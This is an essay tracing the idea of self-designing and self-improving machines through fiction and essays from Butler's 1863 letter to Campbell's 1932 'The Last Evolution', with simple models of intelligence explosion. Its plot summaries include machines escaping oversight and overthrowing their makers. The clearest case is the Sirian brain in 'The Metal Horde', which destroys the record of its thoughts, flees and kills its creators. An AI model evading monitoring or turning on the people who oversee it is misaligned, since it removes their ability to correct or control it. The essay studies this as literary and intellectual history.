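# Science fiction and the idea of self-improving AI, from John W. Campbell's 1930s stories onward

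## What a self-improving machine is, and what counts as influence

John W. Campbell (1910–1971) was an American science fiction writer who edited the magazine *Astounding* (*Analog* from 1960) from 1937 until his death. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* credits him with doing more than anyone else to shape modern American science fiction. In 1932, the year he earned a physics degree, he published "The Last Evolution", a story in which machines design a better machine, which then sets off further rounds of design.

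AI researchers now call such a process recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a machine designs a more capable machine, which is then better at designing the next. Its best-known description outside fiction came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that it would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" appeared 33 years earlier, which is the most obvious reason for a history of the idea to include fiction. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's argument premise by premise and, in a footnote, named Campbell's story as perhaps the most notable antecedent in science fiction. In a follow-up article, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter wrote that the ideas took decades to spread from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers.

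The dates confirm the order of events in that account, but they cannot show that ideas spread, meaning that someone read a story and carried its idea into a laboratory or a journal. The idea is also older than the American magazines. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) traced talk of self-reproducing, evolving machines to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and complained that current debates rarely cover anything before the first digital computers.

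### Four ideas that run together

A machine can repair or copy itself without improving. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a "mending apparatus" maintains a worldwide life-support system until the apparatus itself breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the factory work of making robots, but humans hold the written formula for the living material, and the robots cannot make more robots without it. The term "self-reproducing machine" covers both a single device that copies itself and a society of machines that reproduce collectively.

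Machines can improve through selection, without a designer. Some copies differ from their parents by accident, and those that suit their surroundings last longer and leave more copies. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor tests this by releasing one self-copying robot crab on an island stocked with metal. The crabs multiply and compete, and a large descendant that nobody designed kills him for the metal in his false teeth. Selection improved whatever helped a crab get metal, and skill at designing crabs played no part because no crab designs anything.

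Self-designing machines, by contrast, decide what their successors will be like. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds them in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), whose machines first reproduce and then learn to design their offspring, and in "The Last Evolution". This is a large step beyond copying, but the improvement need not accelerate. A machine might design a successor that weaves faster or lifts more but is no better at design than its parent. Improvement then stops after one generation or continues at whatever pace the original designer could manage.

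Self-improvement is recursive only if the machine gets better at designing improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished software that merely modifies itself (such as a virus that rewrites its code to escape detection), software that improves its own performance, and software that gets better at improving itself. A program whose performance rises in a straight line fails his test for recursive self-improvement, because it is no better at improving itself at the end than at the start. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to present-day AI and concludes that no system in use has convincingly passed it.

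*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The definition therefore does not require one program to rewrite its own code. This matters for the old stories, which rarely contain anything like a program. A single machine that works on itself and a series of machines, each of which designs the next, both count.

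The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is much younger than the stories. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it plausible that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined it around 2001, as an extension of Good's argument. They also complain that people use it inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology, and others mean only full automation of the work. Calling a 1932 story an example of recursive self-improvement therefore applies a later term to it, and a careless reader can read the term's full meaning into a story that contains only part of it.

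### When the loop runs away

Even a true loop need not explode. That depends on how long each redesign takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

| Each later redesign takes | First four redesigns (months) | Total after four | Total after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months | just under 24 months |
| the same time | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months | 120 months |
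| half as long again | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 97.5 months | about 1,360 months |

In the top row, the total time never passes 24 months, however many redesigns there are. In the middle row, progress is steady, and in the bottom row it slows until the tenth redesign alone takes decades.

All this depends on every redesign bringing a comparable gain. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and even an endless series adds only 20 points in all. After the first few redesigns the machines would hardly change, however quickly they redesigned themselves.

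Chalmers gives the usual reason for expecting the times to halve, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) and to Yudkowsky (1996). If each machine needs two years of its own working time to design one that runs twice as fast, the first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Chalmers also supposes that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, and gets infinitely many generations within four years, with both speed and intelligence beyond any finite level. He keeps the two suppositions separate because speed could increase without intelligence, or intelligence without speed.

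He does not believe in the infinity, because he writes that the laws of physics rule it out, but he still sees reason to expect speed and intelligence to approach their physical limits. There is also a more ordinary obstacle. If the top row of the table continued, its eleventh redesign would take under nine hours, but some step in the work may have a minimum length that no designer can shorten. If building and testing the hardware takes at least one month, for example, the sequence runs 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months, and the redesigns continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

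Even if each redesign takes less time than the one before, the total time can still grow without limit. Suppose the redesigns take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, with each time equal to 12 months divided by the redesign's place in the sequence. Ten of them take about 35 months and a hundred take about 62, and the total eventually passes any date. Progress keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no additional human labour or computing power, and "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which ability becomes infinite in finite time. Good used the second term more loosely, requiring only that the machines leave human intelligence far behind.

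Their model replaces the table's invented ratios with something that economists can try to measure. Take the present level of the technology and raise it by 1 per cent. By what percentage does the rate of new improvements rise? Call the answer E. If E is below 1, growth slows and the process fizzles out; if E is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate; if E is above 1, growth feeds on itself. With AI in the picture, E is a sum of two parts:

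E = a + (b × c)

Here *a* is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, *b* is how strongly better algorithms raise the ability of AI systems, and *c* is how strongly more able systems speed up the search for algorithms. If, to use made-up numbers, *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, then E is 0.8 and the loop fizzles, even though machines are helping to improve machines the whole time. If *c* is 0.8 instead, E is 1.1 and the loop doesn't fizzle.

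Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, that put the figure for past discoveries alone well below 1, meaning that ideas get harder to find. For AI in 2026, they make what they call a rough calculation. The loop would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on an index of AI ability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate about 9 per cent and think the number is rising. They admit that this is a thin basis for a forecast, but it does show how much more is needed to support the claim that the process would run away than to write a story in which machines design better machines.

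### The magazines

Campbell's readers met the idea in the pulps, cheap American fiction magazines named for their coarse wood-pulp paper. According to the entry "Pulp" in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the format dates from 1896, when Frank Munsey filled *The Argosy* with nothing but fiction and moved it to pulp paper. Magazines devoted to one genre followed, with detective stories in 1915, westerns in 1919 and love stories in 1921. Science fiction got its own magazine only in April 1926, when Hugo Gernsback started *Amazing Stories*.

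*Astounding*, launched in January 1930, was the first science fiction pulp in the strict sense. Gernsback had given *Amazing* a larger page and better paper to match his technical magazines, and it adopted the pulp format only in October 1933, more than a year after it printed "The Last Evolution". The broader sense of "pulp", meaning any popular fiction magazine from the 1920s to the 1950s, is more convenient and includes both.

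Sources disagree about who bought the pulps. A Vanderbilt University Library exhibition describes them as inexpensive reading for the working class. Mullen (1995), in *From Standard Magazines to Pulps and Big Slicks*, drew on his own collection and trade directories and reached a different conclusion about the early decades. *The Argosy* of November 1905 carried 48 pages of advertising for the same kinds of goods as the respectable general magazines, and Mullen counts it and its rivals as middle-class reading. He dates the pulps' decline in social standing to the 1920s, when advertisements for cars gave way to ones for cheap goods and correspondence courses. During the Depression the pulps, like the cinema, were inexpensive entertainment, and the number of titles on the stands rose from perhaps 40 in 1927 to as many as 200 in 1937.

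*Who read the pulps in 1937?* (Lampkin, 2015) reprints a news item from February 1937 in which the publisher Street & Smith announced the results of interviews with 1,500 magazine buyers at newsstands in 25 cities. Men made up 61.8 per cent of the readers, and the median age was 27, so most readers were not children and more than a third were women. But Street & Smith sold pulps, interviewed buyers only in cities, and combined readers of love stories and westerns with all the others. Lampkin asked the archive that holds the firm's papers for the survey, but the staff found no trace of it.

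Science fiction was a very small part of this trade, and its readers may have differed from the rest. The historian John Cheng studied their letters and clubs in *Astounding Wonder*, which Vint (2012) reviewed in *Pulp Science*. The magazines gave unusual space to readers' letters, in which people argued over whether the science in a story was right, and some of these people joined amateur rocket societies. G. Edward Pendray, a co-founder of the American Interplanetary Society, was a science fiction fan who later worked for the electrical firm Westinghouse. Vint thinks Cheng's archival work is valuable but his conclusion is too strong, because he treats one strand of the letters as representative of them all, while the two most popular stories that Gernsback published did not engage seriously with the science of their day. Still, people like Pendray make it reasonable to ask whether ideas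 passed from the magazines to people who built things.

### What would show influence

The best evidence of influence is a researcher's own statement that a particular story gave them an idea or shaped it. The novelist Forster made a similar acknowledgment when he credited the influence of Samuel Butler, who had written about evolving machines since 1863. But people often make such statements decades later, when they remember the past as neater than it was, and many statements concern a career more than an idea. An engineer may say that science fiction made her want to build computers without saying that it taught her anything about how a machine might improve itself. The absence of a statement is little evidence against influence, since scientists have no obligation to list the magazines they read as teenagers.

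Documented reading or contact is weaker evidence of influence. A citation, a letter to an editor or a friendship with a writer shows that the researcher could have taken the idea from a story. The date of the reading also matters, because a story that the researcher read after publishing an argument cannot have suggested it. Chalmers's footnote, for example, shows that he knew of "The Last Evolution" by 2010. He traces his interest in these ideas to his student days but doesn't mention Campbell there, so the footnote identifies an earlier version of the idea without establishing whether the story influenced him.

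Resemblance is the weakest grade and by far the most common. Taylor and Dorin hear "echoes" of Butler in Wright's "Automata", and the two are alike in that machines displace their makers and only a war on machinery could have prevented it. But Taylor and Dorin offer only this likeness as evidence for Wright, while for Forster they can point to an acknowledgement, and the word "echo" obscures that difference.

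Two authors may resemble each other because both drew on a third. Butler suspected that George Eliot had "cribbed" from his novel *Erewhon* (1872) for an 1879 essay on machines that reproduce and evolve, but Taylor and Dorin say the reality is more complicated. Eliot's narrator, asked where such notions come from, says they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Butler and Eliot were both writing after Darwin, in a country whose factories already used machines to make machines, so either could have come to the subject without the other.

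The same doubt applies to Campbell and Good. Both could have started from Butler, or each could have had the idea independently. Good's core argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses us in all such activities also surpasses us in designing machines. Two people could easily think of an argument this short separately. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists plays and stories alongside scientific papers by date. He introduces it by claiming that these ideas grew gradually as they passed from mind to mind, but in the discussion below it he says one use for such a history is that it may show how often people reach these conclusions independently. A list of dates is consistent with either account. Stronger evidence of influence would be a shared detail that no common source contains, such as an odd name, a particular number or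 a mistake. The idea that machines might one day build better machines is too general to be evidence of this kind.

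## Evolving machines in fiction and essays, 1863–1930

People wrote about machines that copy themselves long before Darwin gave them a reason to think the copies might improve. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over whether animals are machines. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch that could produce another watch. He thought the watch would still need a maker, because a long line of identical watches leaves the design of the first one unexplained. He considered whether the problem would shrink if each earlier watch needed less explaining than the next, but he saw no such tendency in his watches.

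*An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) adds the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler, who promised a life without work in 1833. Etzler's first machines and moulds would make further machines and moulds, and he based his financial calculations on a tenfold increase in their number every year. At that rate, one machine would become a million in six years. The machines would not improve as they multiplied, because they would all come from the same moulds.

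Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) explained how copies could improve over generations. Taylor and Dorin call machines that reproduce, vary and undergo natural selection "evo-replicators". They treat the appearance of this idea in the 1860s as the second major step in their history, after plain copying. Their scheme has no separate class for machines that design their successors, although they note such machines in individual stories.

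### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter, collected in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, begins by observing that machinery had developed quickly, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had developed slowly.

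Butler argues that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. Machines can get smaller as they improve. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thinks watches may one day drive clocks to extinction.

In Butler's account, people keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, an ability he expects to be to machines what intellect has been to humans. People also come to depend on machines and spend more of their lives tending them. Eventually man is to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, well treated but subordinate. This doesn't require machines to want that outcome or to reproduce without help. Butler first writes that the birth of machines "will remain always in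 our hands", then that they may develop reproductive organs after all because people would like them to, but he expects machines to rule in either case.

The last step of Butler's argument is the weak one. He insists that the dependence is mutual, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people as people would be without animals. Mutual dependence doesn't settle who rules, since farmers rule their cattle but also depend on them. The conclusion follows only if people come to need machines more and machines come to need people less, and Butler offers little support for the second condition beyond a joke about "a fertile union between two steam engines". He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

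It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. In 1865 he published a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria", which treats machines as extra limbs that people add to their own bodies. On this view, humans evolve together with their tools, and machines are not a rival species. He also rewrote the first letter twice, and it became "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) and the most influential early argument that machines will come to rule. In the novel, it is a treatise that has persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy most of their machinery. Some reviewers took these chapters for an attack on Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and said he had written them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name.

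*Erewhon* improves the argument that machines can reproduce. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, Butler compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and points out that other machines already make most machines. Some flowers cannot breed without bees, and most ants never breed at all, yet nobody denies that clover and ants reproduce. A machine that needs human help is like the flower that needs bees. The market creates selection pressure, because people pay for machines that "breed better and better". Butler also argues that the human body wastes away, because machines make strong and weak people equally capable and selection no longer favours a strong body. Later writers took up this idea repeatedly.

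In the terms used here, *Erewhon* describes a self-reproducing society of machines that improves through selection. Humans do the selecting and all the designing, so even the most advanced machines never design better ones.

Butler's novel also gives reason for caution about inferring influence from resemblance. Readers put its success down to *The Coming Race* (1871), Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about a superior underground people. Butler replied that he had finished all but the last twenty pages before the first advertisement for that book appeared, and that he had avoided reading it until his final proofs were back at the printer. He then found, to his surprise, "many little points of similarity". This is Butler's own account, given in his defence, but if it is true, two English novels published within about a year of each other shared a number of details without any contact between their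 authors.

### A Cambridge lecture and a quarrel in an essay

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine to a small discussion club in Cambridge. The machine in his paper "Ye Machine" was full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a band, and each repetition would tighten the band, until the movement of one wheel set off the other. Marshall then supposed that the machine could build others like itself, with accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest. He thought a powerful enough machine might discover laws that people had not yet found.

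Marshall therefore described a machine that makes machines and a machine that out-thinks people, but he left the design of each new generation to chance. Taylor and Dorin trace his inspiration to Charles Babbage's calculating machines, Herbert Spencer's evolutionary philosophy and the psychology of the day, but not to Butler. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so it could not have been a printed source for any of the stories.

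George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879) presents an argument about evolving machines between a gloomy narrator and his optimistic friend Trost. Trost holds that machines are extensions of the human body and that every new one calls for new human skill. The narrator answers that machines need less tending as they improve, so they may eventually feed and repair themselves and then reproduce "by some process of fission or budding". It makes no difference to him whether people design this last stage or it arises unforeseen. Natural selection would then remove humans, who would have grown feeble from having so little to do. The machines that replaced them would be unconscious, which the narrator considers an advantage because they would work without fuss.

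The narrator expects progress to continue because "each new invention casts a new light along the pathway of discovery". In the formula from the previous section, E = a + (b × c), this is *a*, the help that past discoveries give to new ones. Machines do none of the discovering. Trost, who is supposed to be the complacent one, comes closer to describing a loop. He says that humanity will act as the "nervous centre" of mechanical development, and that refined machines will in turn produce more refined thinking in the people they set free. Those people can presumably then make better machines. Trost doesn't conclude that this process will speed up. He expects the machines to supply human minds with enough work for many generations, perhaps for aeons.

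The structure of this dialogue gives some support to Butler's suspicion that Eliot had copied him. *Erewhon* presents machines both as rivals to humans and as extra human limbs, and Eliot gives one view to each speaker. But she had plenty of other sources. She read the *Origin* within days of its publication and was a close friend of Spencer, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, wrote about whether animals are machines. Taylor and Dorin add that her title refers to *The Coming Race*, and that many readers had first taken the anonymous *Erewhon* for a sequel to that novel. She may have been alluding openly to both books, in which case "cribbed" is inaccurate.

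In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall argued the opposite while defending divine creation. He seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce, but he wrote that no inventor expects a machine to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". The ability he dismissed as absurd is very close to what a self-improving machine needs. Taylor and Dorin credit the mathematician John von Neumann with showing, some fifty years later, that Hall was wrong.

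### Machines that maintain and copy, 1909–1929

E. M. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler for technique as well as ideas, according to Taylor and Dorin, and praised him as "a master of the oblique". Because that debt was to Butler's work in general, we can only infer that "The Machine Stops" (1909) took its physically degenerate humans from him, but the inference is fair, since Butler had described the same decline. Of the four ideas, the story has self-repair and little else. Forster mentions that the Machine has evolved new "food-tubes" and even "nerve-centres", but he doesn't explain who or what designed them.

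The Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy wrote about machine reproduction in *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), a continuation of *Gulliver's Travels*, which he had translated two years earlier. Gulliver reaches a planet of musical machines called solasi, which build their own kind from metals and minerals in a vast factory. Six or seven solasi assemble each new one and can examine every part before fitting it. Taylor calls the novel the first significant treatment of machine reproduction since Eliot. His account does not suggest that the solasi improve, and their method makes improvement by selection unlikely, because careful inspection removes the accidental differences that selection needs. Taylor notes that Butler had already written about machines that reproduce collectively, but does not claim that Butler influenced Karinthy.

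Karel Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.* (1920) can also reproduce as a group, as long as someone holds the secret formula. They do the labour but leave the designing to humans, and a human scientist makes the change that matters in the play. He gives some robots pain and irritability in an experiment, after which the robots come to despise their masters. They besiege the factory to get the means to make more robots, and show no interest in making better ones.

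The crystallographer J. D. Bernal offered his book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) as serious speculation. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises his plan for hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. A globe would grow, repair itself and reproduce. Bernal suggested that the inhabitants might assemble "a new and better globe" inside the old one, as a crab grows a new shell, or more probably build a separate globe alongside. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and meteoric material, until some colony left the solar system to escape the pressure.

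Design and selection work together here, and people do the designing. Bernal also expected those people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and he regarded "mechanical man" as the true continuation of evolution. Taylor and Dorin note the similarity to Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria", but that similarity is their only evidence of a connection. Bernal thought people would use artificial life as an aid and let it evolve freely only in experiments, and he did not want machines or artificial organisms to take over the evolutionary process.

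### Designers that are not human

Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants", an American pulp story of 1926, features a machine that designs other machines. Professor Detmold builds a conscious brain out of metal and gives it arms. While he is ill in hospital, the brain escapes and begins building giants that attack nearby towns. The brain gives the giants some intelligence of their own, but takes care not to repeat Detmold's mistake of making something powerful enough to revolt.

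Taylor infers from this that the brain could have made its equal if it had wanted to. The loop stops after one round because any designer, whether a machine or a professor, has a motive to build something weaker than itself if it can foresee being overthrown by its successor.

The British author S. Fowler Wright dropped that restraint in "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* printed in 1929. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Wright begins with the accelerating technology of his own time and extends it into the far future. The machines first stop needing people to service them, then reproduce, and then design their own offspring, and the human race dies out. Butler had seen independent reproduction as the one thing machines still lacked. Wright's real addition to the tradition was to treat it as a stage on the way to something more important, machines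 that design their own offspring.

Looking back from the future, his narrator describes people of the early twentieth century who stood in adoration before machines that "self-produced a newspaper or a needle". He writes that they could no more foresee the outcome than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could foresee a cathedral. The comparison suggests that Wright imagined the change as gradual and unplanned, since shelters became cathedrals through a very long series of builders, none of whom planned the whole series. He likewise presents the machines' victory as the next stage of evolution, even though human ingenuity drives the early part of the story and the machines are choosing their own designs by the end.

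Taylor and Dorin report nothing in the plot about later machines being better designers than earlier ones. The acceleration they describe is in human technology at the start of the story, and Taylor describes the rest as the evolution of machines "over many eons". On that evidence, "Automata" contains self-designing machines but not a self-improvement loop in which machines become better at designing their successors.

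Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher and novelist, came closer to imagining a chain of ever more capable designers, but his were biological. His *Last and First Men* (1930) is an imaginary history of eighteen successive human species. The Third Men, who are skilled at altering living things, grow a gigantic human brain that fills a building and depends on machinery in place of a heart. More such brains follow, forming the fourth species. The brains far surpass their makers in science and eventually overthrow them, but then their own progress stalls. They come to see that, without ordinary bodies or feelings, they cannot understand what is worth wanting, so they design the Fifth Men, who combine a powerful brain with a healthy body.

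In this sequence a mind designs a cleverer mind, which then designs its own successor, doing work that the first could not have done. That is most of the structure of recursive self-improvement, and no other work discussed here has as much of it. It differs from the later idea partly because the brains are alive. The Great Brains are also trying to correct a defect in themselves rather than to create better designers. Finally, the process is slow. Stapledon's history covers about two billion years, with long ages between one species and the next.

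### The pace of change

Taylor and Dorin see "glimmerings" of the technological singularity in Butler, and Alan Turing referred to him in the 1950s when he discussed machines that might overtake us. The comparison works if the singularity only means that machines come to surpass people, but not if it also means that their progress speeds itself up. Butler begins with the speed of machines' progress, but human inventors set that speed. New inventions may come faster as old ones accumulate, yet the latest steam engine is no better at inventing than the first. The formula's *c*, the amount by which more capable machines speed up the search for improvements, is therefore zero.

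The other writers imagine even slower change, except for Etzler. Butler expects the machines to overtake us "in the course of ages", and Eliot's narrator thinks of someone who can see "through a thousand years or so". Etzler's machines multiply tenfold every year, but they do not improve. By 1930 fiction had included machines that could design, and even one more intelligent than its maker. None of these works describes a series of designs in which each takes less time than the last because the designer has improved.

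Darwin may be partly responsible for the slow pace of machine evolution in these earlier works. Natural selection takes many generations, and a writer who thinks of machines as a new species is likely to have them evolve just as slowly, even after they have started to design their own offspring and no longer need so much time. Campbell abandoned this slow pace in "The Last Evolution", where one of the last two humans predicts that the machines will advance overnight instead of taking thousands of years for each step.

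## John W. Campbell and "The Last Evolution", 1930–1932

Campbell published his first stories while he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where engineers had recently built a machine that did months of calculation in an afternoon. Vannevar Bush, a professor of electric power transmission who would run American war research in the 1940s, led the engineers. *Time* called him the "General of Physics" in 1944, according to MIT Technology Review's *The General of Physics* (2011).

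Bush's group called the machine the product integraph. An integral is the running total of a quantity that keeps changing, such as the distance a car covers when its speed varies. Bush explained the machine to a student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, in *Automatic Thinking Machine Promises to Alleviate* (October 1927). The machine's main part was an ordinary household electricity meter. The wheel in such a meter turns faster when more power flows, so the number of turns shows the total electricity used. Operators stood along the 35-foot apparatus while paper with plotted curves moved slowly past, and they kept pointers on the curves by hand. The power through the meter rose and fell with the pointers, and the number of turns at the end gave the integral. If the power was 2 units for one minute and 3 for the next, the number of turns was proportional to 5. For a curve that never stayed level,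 the wheel did the same addition continuously.

Bush spoke of a "mechanical mind", although the integraph's operators followed the curves and its meter did the adding. He also compared it, more accurately, to a machine that takes in lumber and chemicals and produces boxes of matches. Bielefeld University's *Bush's Profile Tracer* includes an even bolder description, of a "man-made mind" that transcends human reasoning. People were already saying in print that MIT's calculator could think, so Campbell did not have to invent the idea.

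The group went on to build the differential analyzer, and *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) describes plans for a later one with greater capacity, speed and flexibility. People designed all of these machines, but in two of the stories Campbell published in 1930, which start from the same calculators, the machines gradually take over the design work.

Accounts of Campbell's student days sometimes mention Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The New York Review of Books describes Wiener wandering around the campus and talking at great length to any colleague or student he met, most of whom had only a vague idea of what he meant. A student could easily have met him, but this shows only that Campbell had the opportunity. It would take a letter or a recollection to show that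 the two men talked, and further evidence to show that Wiener said anything about machines that design machines.

Wiener's connection with Bush's calculators is easier to document, though the evidence dates from ten years after Campbell's student stories. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) quotes a September 1940 letter in which Wiener offered Bush his help with the war and suggested ways to improve the differential analyzer.

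### A calculator that makes discoveries

"When the Atoms Failed" appeared in *Amazing Stories* for January 1930, with an editorial note that introduced Campbell as a new author and a student at MIT. He was at most 19 when he wrote it. In a short commentary, the bookseller Ptak calls the story badly written but enjoys its ideas and notes its acknowledgment of Bush's integraph.

The story is set in 1947. The inventor Stephen Waterson lands a spaceship on a New York roof and tells his friend David Gale that a machine invented it, or at least discovered the principles behind it. Gale objects that a machine can't think, and Waterson replies that he is not so sure. He says he began with the integraph that MIT had in 1929, which could solve in minutes problems that would have taken Einstein months. He developed it until it worked out the structure of the atom and showed him how to release atomic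 energy. The machine kept reducing its equations and eventually reached one that showed how to release far more energy by destroying matter completely. Waterson was afraid to test this equation in case the machine had made an error, but the equation was correct. The machine also designed part of the ship's propulsion.

Campbell writes that a man could have done everything Waterson's machine, Bartholemew, did if he had lived long enough and had enough patience, so Ptak is too generous in calling it super-intelligent. The machine never works on its own design, and people choose its problems. When Martian ships approach Earth, Waterson tells his assistant Wright which equation to integrate and between which limits, and Wright returns with the answer and six converted projectors.

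In the formula E = a + (b × c), *c* was zero for Butler's machines. Bartholemew speeds up research enormously, so its *c* is large, but its discoveries concern atoms and spaceships and do not make it a better calculator. Its *b* is therefore zero, and there is still no loop.

Computing research clearly fed this story. Campbell named MIT's machine in print and made Waterson's an improved version of it.

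### "The Metal Horde"

In April, *Amazing* printed a sequel, Campbell's "The Metal Horde" (1930). It takes place in 1961, when Waterson is president of a union of Earth, Mars and Venus. A fleet from Sirius arrives after a journey of 1,600 years, and its machines land on Mars and begin to multiply. Fifty-eight automatic factories dig up soil, turn it into whatever elements they need, and each release a fighting ship every eleven seconds. Together they make almost 19,000 ships an hour, compared with 5,000 from the factories of the three planets. Other machines build transports, and each new transport releases another factory and more builders.

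Later in the war the worker machines copy themselves in "a steady geometrical series", and the fleet grows from about 200,000 ships to more than 200 million in roughly three days, doubling about every seven hours. By comparison, Etzler's machines of 1833 took a year to multiply tenfold.

In Campbell's second story, the new ships are no better than the old ones, but the humans improve their designs during the war. They invent a device that protects pilots in violent turns, then a ray with a range of sixty miles instead of twenty-five, and finally a field that shuts down the enemy's engines. With this field they defeat two hundred million ships and win the war. Waterson needs many weeks of calculation to work out the theory behind the field, using a new integraph that he says is far more advanced than the one MIT developed in 1927.

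The victors then learn where the horde came from. On a planet of Sirius, engineers had extended their calculating machines until the machines produced equations that they could not solve. One man used them to calculate the design of a machine that could. He stated the problem wrongly, and the resulting machine could solve only simple problems, but it could pick out the relevant facts from a mixture, which no earlier machine had done. After that, people described the machine they wanted, and worker machines designed and built it. Within a decade there was a brain as large as a building that could set problems for itself. It discovered how to release the energy of matter and used that energy to design another brain, which no human could have conceived and which could travel through space.

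A machine therefore designs a superior machine in Campbell's fiction more than two years before "The Last Evolution". The Sirians then lost control of the new brain. They had kept a record of its every thought, but one day they found the record destroyed, and the next day the brain had left the planet. Some of them had seen the danger and built yet another brain, to which they gave an emotion like loyalty or gratitude. It advised them to destroy all the others, but the warning came too late. The escaped brain hid on the outermost planet, built an army there, and in a week killed everyone on the Sirian worlds except a group in a hidden spaceship.

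The escaped brain built others to govern for it. After the survivors destroyed it, the remaining brains were evenly matched. Any of them could have designed a brain capable of conquering the rest, but Campbell explains that the designer would have had to submit to it too, so the brains fought one another instead. The same fear kept the atom-powered brain in Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926) from making its 300-foot robots powerful enough to revolt.

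### How the machines redesign themselves in 2538

HiLobrow's *Radium Age* cites the historian Mike Ashley, who described 1930 as the year of "super-science fiction" because of Campbell, E. E. Smith and others. In "When the Atoms Failed" and "The Metal Horde", inventors respond to an invasion with new weapons within hours or days. These war stories, in which the enemy fleet is already on its way, may have given Campbell the pace that earlier writers on machine evolution lacked.

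Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) is another invasion story. In the year 2538 only two million people are left. Most of them play games, and intelligent machines do all the work. A few people still do research alongside the machines. The machines reason step by step and always reach the right answer in the end, while a human can jump to an answer without knowing how or why. Then the Outsiders arrive from another star and sweep the ground with a green beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are several days away.

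Before the main series begins, a machine called X-5638 has already improved itself by adding new tentacles and force-beams. It also builds itself a copy of the enemy's defensive screen while the scientists are still discussing how the screen works. Roal, a leading human scientist, remarks that people need thousands of years to change themselves.

In the laboratories, nearly all the machines then work together to build a new brain-machine, F-1. They feed into it everything the science-machines know, which fills only about a tenth of its memory. They also give it a new kind of mechanism for combining thoughts. After a day it becomes conscious, already knowing all of physics, chemistry and biology.

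F-1 first asks Roal what he is thinking. Roal is puzzling over the hydrogen atom, whose electron drops closer and closer to the proton but never reaches it. He guesses that if the two ever crossed the barrier between them, they might curve space so much that they would end up in a new one. F-1 answers that no logic could lead to this idea, but that it can check the idea, and "working backwards, it is perfect". F-1 then uses the idea to build F-2, a machine half Roal's size powered by the destruction of matter, an energy source people had known about for six centuries but never managed to use.

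The work burns out F-1's generators. F-2 notes that repairs are possible but not worthwhile, because "my type is better", and dissolves F-1 into its atoms. It then builds C-R-U-1, a coordinator rather than a scientist, which directs the machines as they produce nearly ten thousand small fighting ships within hours. F-2 also works out how to make the green beam and wrongly declares that no screen can stop it. The Outsiders have such a screen and win the battle, and their beams kill everyone on Earth except Roal and his colleague Trest. F-2 has discovered the screen by then, but can protect only two people.

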